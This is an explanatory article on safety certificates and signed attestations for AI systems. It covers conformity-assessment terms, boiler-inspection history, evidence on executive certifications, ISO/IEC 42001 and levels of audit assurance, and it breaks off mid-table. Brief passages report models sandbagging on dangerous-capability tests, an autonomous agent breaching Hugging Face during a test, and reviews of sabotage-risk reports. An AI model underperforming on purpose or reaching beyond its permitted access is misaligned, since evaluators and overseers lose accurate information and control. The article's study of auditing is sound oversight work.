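# Safety certificates and signed conformance attestations for AI systems: who signs, what is attested, and how they are audited

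## Declarations, attestations, certificates and licences: what each term means

A safety attestation for an AI system is a statement that the system, or the company behind it, meets specified safety requirements. A named party issues it after a review of the evidence and can later be held accountable for it. Manufacturers and governments have relied on such statements since the nineteenth century, first for steam boilers and later for aircraft, medical devices and software. Lawmakers have recently begun to ask companies that train the most powerful AI models for them.

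Public debate tends to conflate these terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for several related practices, in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model. Each of these commits the outsider to something quite different.

Suppose a developer releases version 1.0 of a model, M, and someone signs the statement "M's safeguards meet requirement R". R requires the safeguards to block at least 95 of 100 attempts, drawn from a fixed list, to get help with building a biological weapon. From this statement alone, a reader cannot tell who made the attempts, who judged the results, what the signer gains if M sells, or whether the statement still holds for version 1.1. The terms defined below serve mostly to answer these questions.

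### The standard definitions

Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", although an honest assessment may instead demonstrate that M falls short. A specified requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated", whether detailed or general. R, with its 95 attempts in 100, is detailed. "The developer shall adequately reduce catastrophic risk" is general and leaves far more to the assessor's judgement.

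An attestation is the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements. Its scope is the objects or characteristics it covers. For M, the scope might be version 1.0 and its safeguards against biological misuse, which would exclude version 1.1 and everything else that M might do wrong. ISO/IEC caution that the assurance in such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so any penalty for a false statement has to come from a contract or law outside the standard.

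The standard then classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the object assessed. A first party provides the object or is the object, so M's developer and its investors are first parties. An outside consultant whom the developer hires and controls is also a first party. A second party has a user's interest in the object. Second parties include buyers, consumer groups, and regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

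Three words follow from this sorting:

- A **declaration** is a first-party attestation. When a manufacturer makes one about its own product, the usual name is a declaration of conformity.
- **Certification** is a third-party attestation about a product, process, person or organisation.
- **Accreditation** is a third-party attestation about an assessor. It conveys that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

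ISO/IEC have no term for second-party attestation. They also use "accreditation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and more narrowly than they did before the standard's first edition in 2004. That edition explained that the earlier definition would have applied equally well to the certification of persons. Under current usage, an accreditation body can accredit the laboratory that tests M, but nobody can accredit M itself, or M's developer as a developer.

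The standard also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor who takes no orders from M's developer and badly wants next year's contract may be independent but not impartial. The definition of a third party requires independence and the absence of a user's interest, but does not bar the developer from paying for the audit.

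### The chain of trust

A signature is one link in a longer chain, and different people stand behind different links. For M the chain might run as follows.

| Link | What happens with M | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Someone writes down R before the assessment starts | A legislature, a standards body or the developer |
| Evidence | Testers try to get past M's safeguards and record the results | The developer's test team, or an outside laboratory or evaluator |
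| Review and decision | A reviewer asks whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, then decides whether they demonstrate R | The body that will issue the statement |
| Signed statement | A signatory issues "M 1.0's safeguards meet R", with its scope | The signatory |
| Reliance | A hospital buys M, or an insurer sets a premium | Whoever acts on the statement and loses if it is wrong |
| Surveillance | Someone repeats parts of the assessment at intervals or after changes | The signatory, with the developer reporting changes |
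| Suspension or withdrawal | The statement lapses for a time, or for good | The signatory |

The review is the link that outsiders see least. A reviewer considers whether the evidence was suitable, adequate and effective for the question. Suppose M blocked 97 of the 100 listed attempts, but all 100 were in English and M answers in forty languages. The tests satisfy R as worded. A careful reviewer would see that the list misses much of the danger, but could do little except narrow the scope or send R back to whoever wrote it. If the first link is weak, the resulting statement can be true but of little use, even when all the later links hold.

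Surveillance matters more for AI than for most products because AI systems keep changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. For M, one such assumption might be that the developer has not retrained the filter that screens requests.

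Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the body that issued a statement has the power to suspend or cancel it. A certificate comes from an outside body, but a declaration comes from the developer, who would have to retract a claim that supports a product it is still selling.

An accreditation body may attest that the signatory is competent. The accreditation body's own authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. The chain of attestations must end with an institution that people trust for reasons other than an attestation.

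### Evaluations, audits, licences and pledges

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it. "M blocked 97 of 100 attempts" is an evaluation result and includes no judgement about whether 97 is enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers it still notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Flaws in an evaluation make any certificate based on it less reliable.

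In an audit, the auditor compares findings with criteria set beforehand and reports how far the two agree. An audit may lead to a certificate, but many end in a report listing shortcomings. Audits also vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the level of assurance each one provides. They also warn of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor took on. For example, the public may believe that an auditor has ruled out fraud when the auditor only checked documents the company supplied.

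ISO/IEC apply verification to claims about results already obtained and validation to the plausibility of a claim for an intended future use, though the two terms are often used as synonyms. An assessor can verify that M's safeguards blocked 97 attempts last Tuesday, but can only validate the claim that they will withstand next year's attackers.

A licence is a permission that changes what its holder may lawfully do, whereas a certificate informs its readers. A government can make a certificate a condition of a licence. The licence holder need not be the AI developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, the licence would go to the organisations that verify developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigned for this model, welcomed the government's power to revoke the licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Registration is weaker than a certificate or a licence.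 California will require auditors of AI compliance with state law to register from 2029, but it does not require developers to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

A voluntary pledge is a promise about future conduct, and it can be made without anyone having reviewed any evidence. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A promise to undergo an audit may well lead to an attestation, but the public has only the promise until the audit takes place.

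### Four signatures on the same sentence

Now let the signer of "M's safeguards meet requirement R" vary while the sentence stays fixed.

A declaration is a statement signed by the developer. The developer knows M better than anyone and can test it without negotiating for access, but it loses money if M does not conform. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. A declaration still has value when the law punishes false ones, because it ties a specific claim to a specific company.

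A document signed by a paid auditor is a certificate if the auditor is independent of the developer. The auditor has less to lose than the developer from bad findings about the AI system, but often still has something to lose. Many AI assessors are small organisations, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry that they depend on the companies whose products they examine. The auditor also sees only what the developer shows, so the certificate's reliability depends largely on how much access the auditor had.

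If a state agency signs, the standard's labels fit less well. The agency looks like a second party, but ISO/IEC have no noun for a second party's attestation, and most people would call the agency's signature an approval. The signature also differs in legal force, because an agency with the power to license can keep M off the market, though its staff may not be able to judge M's safeguards.

Hardware can produce a digitally signed record that a particular test program ran on M's exact weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and returned 97 out of 100. That record may be better proof of what ran than any person could give. But ISO/IEC define all three parties as persons or organisations, so a chip cannot be one of them. A chip also does not decide whether the program was a fair test of R, so a person or organisation has to be accountable for choosing it.

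### The boiler inspectors

Large-scale private safety inspection began with steam boilers, which ran at high pressure, often among workers, and cracked or ran dry without warning. Prussia had required approval for boilers since 1831 and sent officials to inspect them from 1856. These officials were at first local policemen and later surveyors or master builders. Most lacked the knowledge to inspect boilers properly, according to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*. In 1855, English factory owners founded the Manchester Steam Users Association to inspect its members' boilers.

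Baden, in the south-west, had no inspections. On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. The cause was a crack that an inspector could have found in time. Twenty-two entrepreneurs founded an association on 6 January 1866 to inspect and insure boilers, according to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*. Few others wanted to join until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all boiler operators to do so. The association could then hire its first engineer, Carl Isambert, who toured the region and found design faults, wedged safety valves and owners who did not know how to run their machines.

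Until 1881 Germany had no uniform, binding principles for testing boiler materials, and these inspectors decided for themselves what a sound boiler was. The association is also hard to classify in the modern scheme because the boiler owners ran it and collectively controlled the inspector, though no single owner did.

Private inspectors gradually gained legal authority. After 1884 the Prussian associations could grant operating permits as well as inspect, and in 1900 an imperial regulation gave them legal authority over boilers, including those of non-members. They took the name TÜV, short for technical inspection association, in the later 1930s, and their successors now test a wide range of products, including cars and medical devices.

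TÜV Rheinland, one of those successors, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from 3 per 10,000 to 1 per 10,000. The figures come from an interested party, and inspection can't be credited with the whole improvement, because over the same years engineers agreed on rules for materials and design and the associations trained the stokers. TÜV inspection has also never guaranteed safety. In 2019 a dam in Brazil collapsed soon after TÜV Süd had inspected it, killing hundreds, according to DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained*.

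Koivula and Tlaie use the Mannheim story as a guide for AI and urge companies and governments to establish trusted inspectors before the first disaster. The parallel seems right about institutions but weaker about evidence, because Isambert could see a wedged valve, while an assessor of M has to infer from a sample of attempts how the safeguards will behave against people trying new methods.

The question became pressing for AI in 2026 because of an actual breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that began during an internal test. The same month Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of the largest developers, and California's law on auditors followed in September.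 OpenAI backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. During the Illinois debate, however, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has merit when a requirement is vague, because the auditor then has to decide what the standard is as well as whether the developer meets it.

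## Why regulators and buyers ask for a signature

A regulator or a hospital could simply read what M's developer publishes and draw its own conclusions. The case for demanding a signature as well is an argument in four steps:

1. The developer knows more about the system than the people who rely on it.
2. A signature ties the developer to an exact claim and to a responsible person.
3. Signing a false claim costs the signer something.
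4. So signed claims are, on the whole, truer than unsigned ones.

All four steps are open to dispute. Much of the evidence comes from company accounts, because American law has made executives sign them since 2002. After frauds at Enron and other companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act extended the duty to all listed companies that summer. The Act calls these signatures certifications, but in ISO/IEC's terms they are declarations, because the officers sign for their own company.

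### What outsiders cannot see

For AI, Brundage and colleagues argue that users, insurers, investors and policymakers all need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Many of the details are confidential, and interpreting them takes an expert. A hospital that buys M can't see which tests the developer ran but left out of the published results. Regulators have a further motive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, notes that the state has limited resources and expertise to do audits itself, and that audits leave a paper trail for courts that later have to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

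The case for asking a developer to sign depends only on the developer knowing more about the system than regulators and buyers do. It has the logs, the weights and the staff who built the system, though it may still miss a risk. OpenAI, for one, apparently did not foresee the Hugging Face breach.

Another objection is that outsiders may already know enough. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that had to sign by 14 August 2002. If investors had learned anything new from the signatures, share prices should have moved when companies signed or failed to sign. They found no significant movement in either group and called certification a "non-event". More than 95% of the companies signed on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or known to have accounting problems. Haslem told Florida State University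 (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

Others read the same episode differently. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that shares in companies whose officers signed did better, on average, than their usual relation to the market would predict. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at 40 banking companies and estimated a gain of 0.85 to 1 percentage point, with larger gains for banks whose assets outsiders find hard to value. The gain on the day of signing was statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures settled investors' doubts about the rest.

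The dispute over the full set of companies is unresolved, but the bank result fits the first premise well, since the signature seems to have been most valuable when readers could see little for themselves. M's developer is probably closer to a bank than to an ordinary manufacturer in how little outsiders can see. But the banks also filed quarterly reports that the Federal Reserve reviewed and spot-checked, so their investors never had to rely on the signature alone.

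### What the signature pins down

Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with each periodic report. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* explains that the certification must include their conclusions about the company's controls and a statement that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by employees with a significant role in those controls. Section 906 adds a signed statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman in 2002, said the commission wanted executives "taking personal responsibility for their companies' filings", according to Mondo Visione's *SEC staff completes processing of CEO/CFO statements*.

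A developer's safety web page usually names no one who is responsible for its claims, and the company can edit it at will. When the head of safety signs the statement "M 1.0 blocked 97 of the 100 listed attempts on 3 March", a named person is responsible for a specific claim that someone could later show to be false.

Lawyers can remove much of this precision. In August 2023 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that investors could not sue over the section 302 certifications in a case about an insurer's misstated accounts. It treated the certifications as opinions, partly because the officers had signed "based on [the] knowledge" they had. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, adds that many companies have junior officers certify their own areas. These sub-certifications can involve the people who know the facts,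 but they can also let the chief executive shift blame to them.

A signed claim may also be precise but nearly irrelevant. The version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 required each auditor to sign and date a statement that the audit "was completed". An auditor could truthfully sign this even if the system had failed every test, so a reader would have to check the audit's results to learn how the system performed.

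These are mostly drafting faults, which whoever writes the requirement can correct. A specific figure such as "97 of 100" is much harder to pass off as an opinion than "our safeguards are adequate". The Second Circuit also left some room for liability. The investors lost partly because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved what they signed or had made no meaningful inquiry.

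### What a false signature costs

The penalties in section 906 are severe on paper. An officer who knowingly signs a false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The maximum fine rises to $5 million for wilful violations (statute as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, 2026).

In practice, few executives have been penalized solely for signing a false certification. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) describe the SEC's enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent" in *Unflexed Muscle*. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions against chief executives and finance chiefs over false certifications between 2020 and 2024. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024 alone. In more than twenty years, it has apparently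 brought one case based solely on a knowingly false certification and none based solely on a negligent one. According to Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), two appeals courts have also rejected private plaintiffs' argument that a false certification alone supports a strong inference of intent to deceive.

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. CNN/Money (2005) put the accounting fraud there at $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges*. On 28 June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count.

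Only one of the 36 counts concerned Scrushy's certification. Lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) credited much of the verdict to a sympathetic local jury, but they also saw a problem with the certification charge, because jurors who doubted that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud were unlikely to find that he had knowingly certified its results. Even with his signature, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, which was the hard part.

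Scrushy did pay eventually. The SEC settled its fraud claims against him for $81 million in 2007, and in 2009 a civil court held him liable for $2.88 billion, which his lawyers said he did not have, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). This is the best reply to the objection, because lawsuits and lost business can punish a false signer even when the criminal law does not. But it is only a partial reply, because the third premise requires a penalty that comes from signing, and Scrushy would presumably have faced the same fraud claims if he had never signed anything. The penalties in the new AI laws have little enforcement record so far.

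### When only the safe developer signs

Economists would call a signature a signal if signing is worthwhile for someone who has the quality it attests to, but not for someone who lacks it.

Suppose signing brings M's developer 10 in extra sales, and a finding that the signed claim is false costs it 100. Inspectors wrongly find against a safe developer 2% of the time and catch an unsafe one 20% of the time. A safe developer signs because its expected loss of 2 is smaller than the gain of 10, while an unsafe developer has an expected loss of 20 and does not sign. A buyer who knows these odds can infer from the signature that M is safe without seeing any test results.

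If inspectors catch only 5% of unsafe developers, an unsafe developer expects to lose 5 by signing, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it signs too. Since every developer signs, the signature doesn't help the buyer tell safe developers from unsafe ones.

| Benefit of signing | Cost if found false | Unsafe developers caught | Safe developer's net gain | Unsafe developer's net gain | Who signs |
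|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 8 | −10 | Safe only |
| 10 | 100 | 5% | 8 | 5 | Both |
| 10 | 300 | 5% | 4 | −5 | Safe only |
| 25 | 100 | 20% | 23 | 5 | Both |

As the third row shows, a heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. When inspectors catch 5% of unsafe developers, any penalty between 200 and 500 deters them but leaves safe developers willing to sign. If inspectors find against safe and unsafe developers equally often, however, every penalty deters both or neither. A court also can't collect more than the signer owns, which gave Scrushy's creditors reason to worry.

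The last row matters for a fast-growing industry because a fine that deters false signatures in a small market can stop deterring them as the market grows and a signature becomes worth more, even if inspectors are just as good.

The example assumes that the developer knows whether M is safe. A developer that thought M was as likely to be safe as unsafe would expect to lose 11 by signing (half of 2 plus half of 20), so it would do better to test M first and sign only if M passed. A conclusive test would be worth up to 4. A developer that was already 90% sure M was safe would sign without testing, and the same test would be worth only 1. A signature can therefore give a doubtful developer a reason to test, but it gives an overconfident one much less reason.

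### Whether signing changes conduct

Signed claims might be more accurate because dishonest developers decline to sign, as in the example, or because signing makes people more careful or honest. The first explanation requires that developers be free to refuse. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (Vermeer, 2014) found that companies that voluntarily included a certification were less likely to manage their reported earnings upwards. When the law requires everyone to sign, few refuse, as in August 2002, so most of any improvement has to come from people being more careful or honest.

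There is little evidence on conduct under the 2002 rules. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* reports that the SEC's order reduced overstatement of earnings more than understatement, but the results held under only one of two estimation methods.

For some years, psychology research seemed to show an easy way to make signed reports more honest, which was to have people sign at the top of a form, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reached this conclusion from three studies published in the journal PNAS in 2012. In the first, 101 people solved number puzzles for $1 each and reported their own scores, unaware that the experimenters could check them. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. The second was also a laboratory study, with 60 participants.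 The third used 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty.

Governments around the world tried to apply the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six studies with 5,794 participants, none of which found an effect. One directly repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about a tenth the size of the original. The team, which included all five of the original researchers, also noticed that the odometer readings of the two groups in the insurance study had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed.

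The insurance data turned out to be fabricated. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, showed in 2021 that customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, that nobody had driven more than 50,000, and that half the records were near-copies of the other half in a different font. The bloggers could not tell who had fabricated the data. PNAS's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), a co-author of the paper. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a later post by the bloggers, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), presented evidence that someone had also moved rows by hand between conditions in the first study. It identified Francesca Gino as the only author involved in collecting and analysing that study's data. Gino has denied fraud. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure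 and cuts ties* (2025).

The failed replication by Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last, a narrower question than people often assume. They explicitly made no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. The evidence on that question is more encouraging. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which offering a truth-telling oath cut the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though the statistical support was weak. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit across several studies, and one study in which the oath made people less honest.

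*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could evade tax by under-reporting their earnings. Of 21 oaths, 10 raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The participants risked no punishment and played for small sums, so the study is weak evidence about how a company with billions at stake would behave, but better evidence about how to word an oath. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that statements such as "I am an honest person" had no effect, while the best oath named the particular income that the person was about to report. That oath cut the share of tax lost from 21% to 11.6%, and it worked better when people typed it out than when they only ticked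 a box.

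## What a safety attestation can be about

A statement about M can be specific or general, like the oaths in the tax experiment. Nobody could check the statement "M is safe", because it doesn't refer to a stated requirement. A signer can vouch for at least five narrower things.

| Object | Statement about M | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | "M's developer manages AI risk as ISO/IEC 42001 requires" | Whether M behaves safely |
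| Adherence to the developer's own framework | "The developer followed its frontier AI framework when it released M" | Whether the framework demands enough |
| Test result | "M 1.0 blocked 97 of the 100 listed attempts" | How M copes with other attempts |
| Legal conformity | "M meets the requirements of this law" | Whether M poses risks that the law omits |
| Remaining risk | "The remaining risk of biological misuse is acceptable" | How large the risk is, and who finds it acceptable |

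### Certifying how a company manages AI

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is the international standard for AI management systems. To get a certificate, an organisation has to write an AI policy, assess the risks its AI systems pose to individuals and societies, choose controls to reduce those risks, and audit itself.

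The organisation makes most of the important choices, including which of its activities the system covers and which risks are acceptable. ISO supplies a list of reference controls, but the organisation may leave some out if it documents its reasons. Its own management then accepts the remaining risk.

Suppose M's developer decides that blocking 40 of the 100 attempts is enough. A certifier can ask whether the developer followed a proper process and considered the people a biological weapon might kill. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass mark for M, so the certifier would struggle to refuse a certificate just because 40 is too low. The developer could therefore hold a valid certificate while selling an unsafe model.

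Certifiers are fairly open about this. TÜV NORD explains that the standard covers how an organisation governs AI, whereas a technical standard covers how to design an individual system. DQS, another certifier, warns that the standard does not by itself confer compliance with the EU AI Act. BSI, the British standards body, says management-system certification demonstrates, among other things, that an organisation can consistently achieve "its stated policy and objectives", which the organisation chooses itself.

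Companies' announcements are easier to misread. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited certifier. Anthropic (2025) listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. Schellman certified the management system that should ensure such testing happens, but a hurried reader might conclude that it had tested Anthropic's Claude models. ISO (2025) has since published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These requirements may improve the certifiers, but the certificate still covers the management system.

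The certificate still has some value, because a developer with no process for assessing risk would presumably fail, and one that passes has to record who accepted the risk of releasing M. But the certificate does not extend to the developer's customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers that its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a specified list of services, and that using those services does not certify the customer.

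### Checking a developer against its own framework

Several developers publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Anyone can read and criticise the framework, but only someone with inside access can check whether staff followed it as a release date approached. This is worth checking because Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

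Suppose the framework for M requires only that staff test for biological misuse and that a senior manager review the results. M blocks 40 of 100 attempts, and the manager reads the results and approves the release. An auditor could truthfully sign that the developer followed its framework. A rival whose framework required blocking 95 attempts, but whose released model blocked 94, would get a worse report even though its model was much safer. If readers look only at the auditor's conclusion, developers have a reason to promise less.

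Auditing rules offer some protection. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, requires suitable criteria because without them each reader may interpret the conclusion differently. An auditor could therefore object to a framework that promised only "appropriate" tests. But a rule can be precise enough to audit and still be far too weak, such as one requiring M to block 30 of 100 attempts.

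Someone other than the developer therefore has to set a minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. In January 2026, however, they saw few substantive standards in existing regulation, which generally required only that companies have safety and security policies of some kind.

### Test results, legal conformity and remaining risk

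"M 1.0 blocked 97 of the 100 listed attempts" is the easiest of the five statements to check, because another tester could repeat the test with the same list and version. It may still mislead if the developer trained M on the list or the testers used a configuration that no customer has. Some models also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

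EU product law relies heavily on statements of legal conformity, which cover only the risks that legislators chose to address. Brundage and colleagues compared several regimes across four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judged that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier developers, fully covered only information security and left out social harms. M could comply with both laws even if it deepened a lonely user's dependence on it.

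The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable comes closest to what the public wants to know. It combines an estimate with a value judgement. An expert can check whether the evidence supports the estimate that a risk is "very low". But whether very low is low enough depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, and an auditor has no special authority to judge that.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk estimates. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that two Claude models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating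 research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this second argument.

METR's conclusion was about how well the company's argument supported its claim, and a badly supported claim can still be true. The company can repair a weak argument with more evidence or a better report, but if the risk itself is too high, it has to change the model or its safeguards.

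### When the model changes

Suppose an auditor certifies that M 1.0's safeguards meet R. The developer then fine-tunes M (trains it further) for a chemicals company, gives M a web browser and the ability to run code, and lets its own researchers use a version without filters. The auditor's statement is still true of the system it examined, but it is a poor guide to any of these three versions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company's work as a finding about the whole.

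Fine-tuning changes M's weights, so the old tests were run on a different model. Adding tools doesn't change the weights, but it lets M chain together many steps that each look harmless. Smaller changes can matter too, such as a looser filter or a new rule that sends some users to another model.

Internal use is the hardest to see from outside. Developers keep many versions of their models, and some internal tools have wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the public M would miss these versions and tools. It would also miss weak security around the stored weights, which matters because a thief who copied the weights could run M without its filters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at this neglected area in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

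Certification schemes deal with change partly through expiry dates. IAS (2021), an accreditation body, describes the usual three-year cycle for management systems: an initial audit in two stages, surveillance audits in the first and second years, and recertification in the third. Some certifiers issue one-year certificates instead, to make sure clients pay for the next audit and to limit misuse. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice as inconsistent with the three-year cycle. Three years may suit a company's policies, but it is much too long for M, because a developer that adjusted M every week would make about 50 changes between annual audits.

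The other method is to require a new assessment after a big enough change. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a hospital began using M to decide which patients to treat first, that would be a new purpose. A new filter is harder to classify, and the developer, who is usually the first to decide, saves money by calling it minor. Many changes that are each too small to require a new assessment can also add up to a large one.

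Both methods depend on clients being honest. For example, TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification procedure* (2026) requires clients to report major changes when preparing for a surveillance audit.

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor filters and settings continuously. Each certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and define what counts as a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should require recertification. Software can detect a new filter at once, but it may not detect that attackers have found a better method, which makes M more dangerous even if M has not changed.

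The document under review can also change. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then the version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews and described the differences. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research, and promised another if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

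A statement can also cover some changes in advance, as change plans do for medical AI. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Small updates then don't each need a new review, but the scope must be narrow enough to exclude a model that is dangerous in a new way.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can sign statements about the same object after doing very different amounts of work. The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, M 1.0 blocked 97 of the 100 attempts". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. An auditor might rerun the attempts for reasonable assurance, but only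 read the logs and question the test team for limited assurance. Neither level gives certainty, partly because auditors work from samples.

Limited assurance can mean anything from slightly more than trivial confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. IAASB says the level is hard to quantify, so readers have to rely on the auditor's summary of the work. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, adds that the same questions provide less assurance when the subject is unfamiliar. An auditor who reviews half-year accounts already knows the company's books from the annual audit, whereas a company's carbon footprint may come from one employee's spreadsheet. Evidence about M probably resembles the spreadsheet more, because AI developers have no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping.

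Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | Feasible now |
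| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
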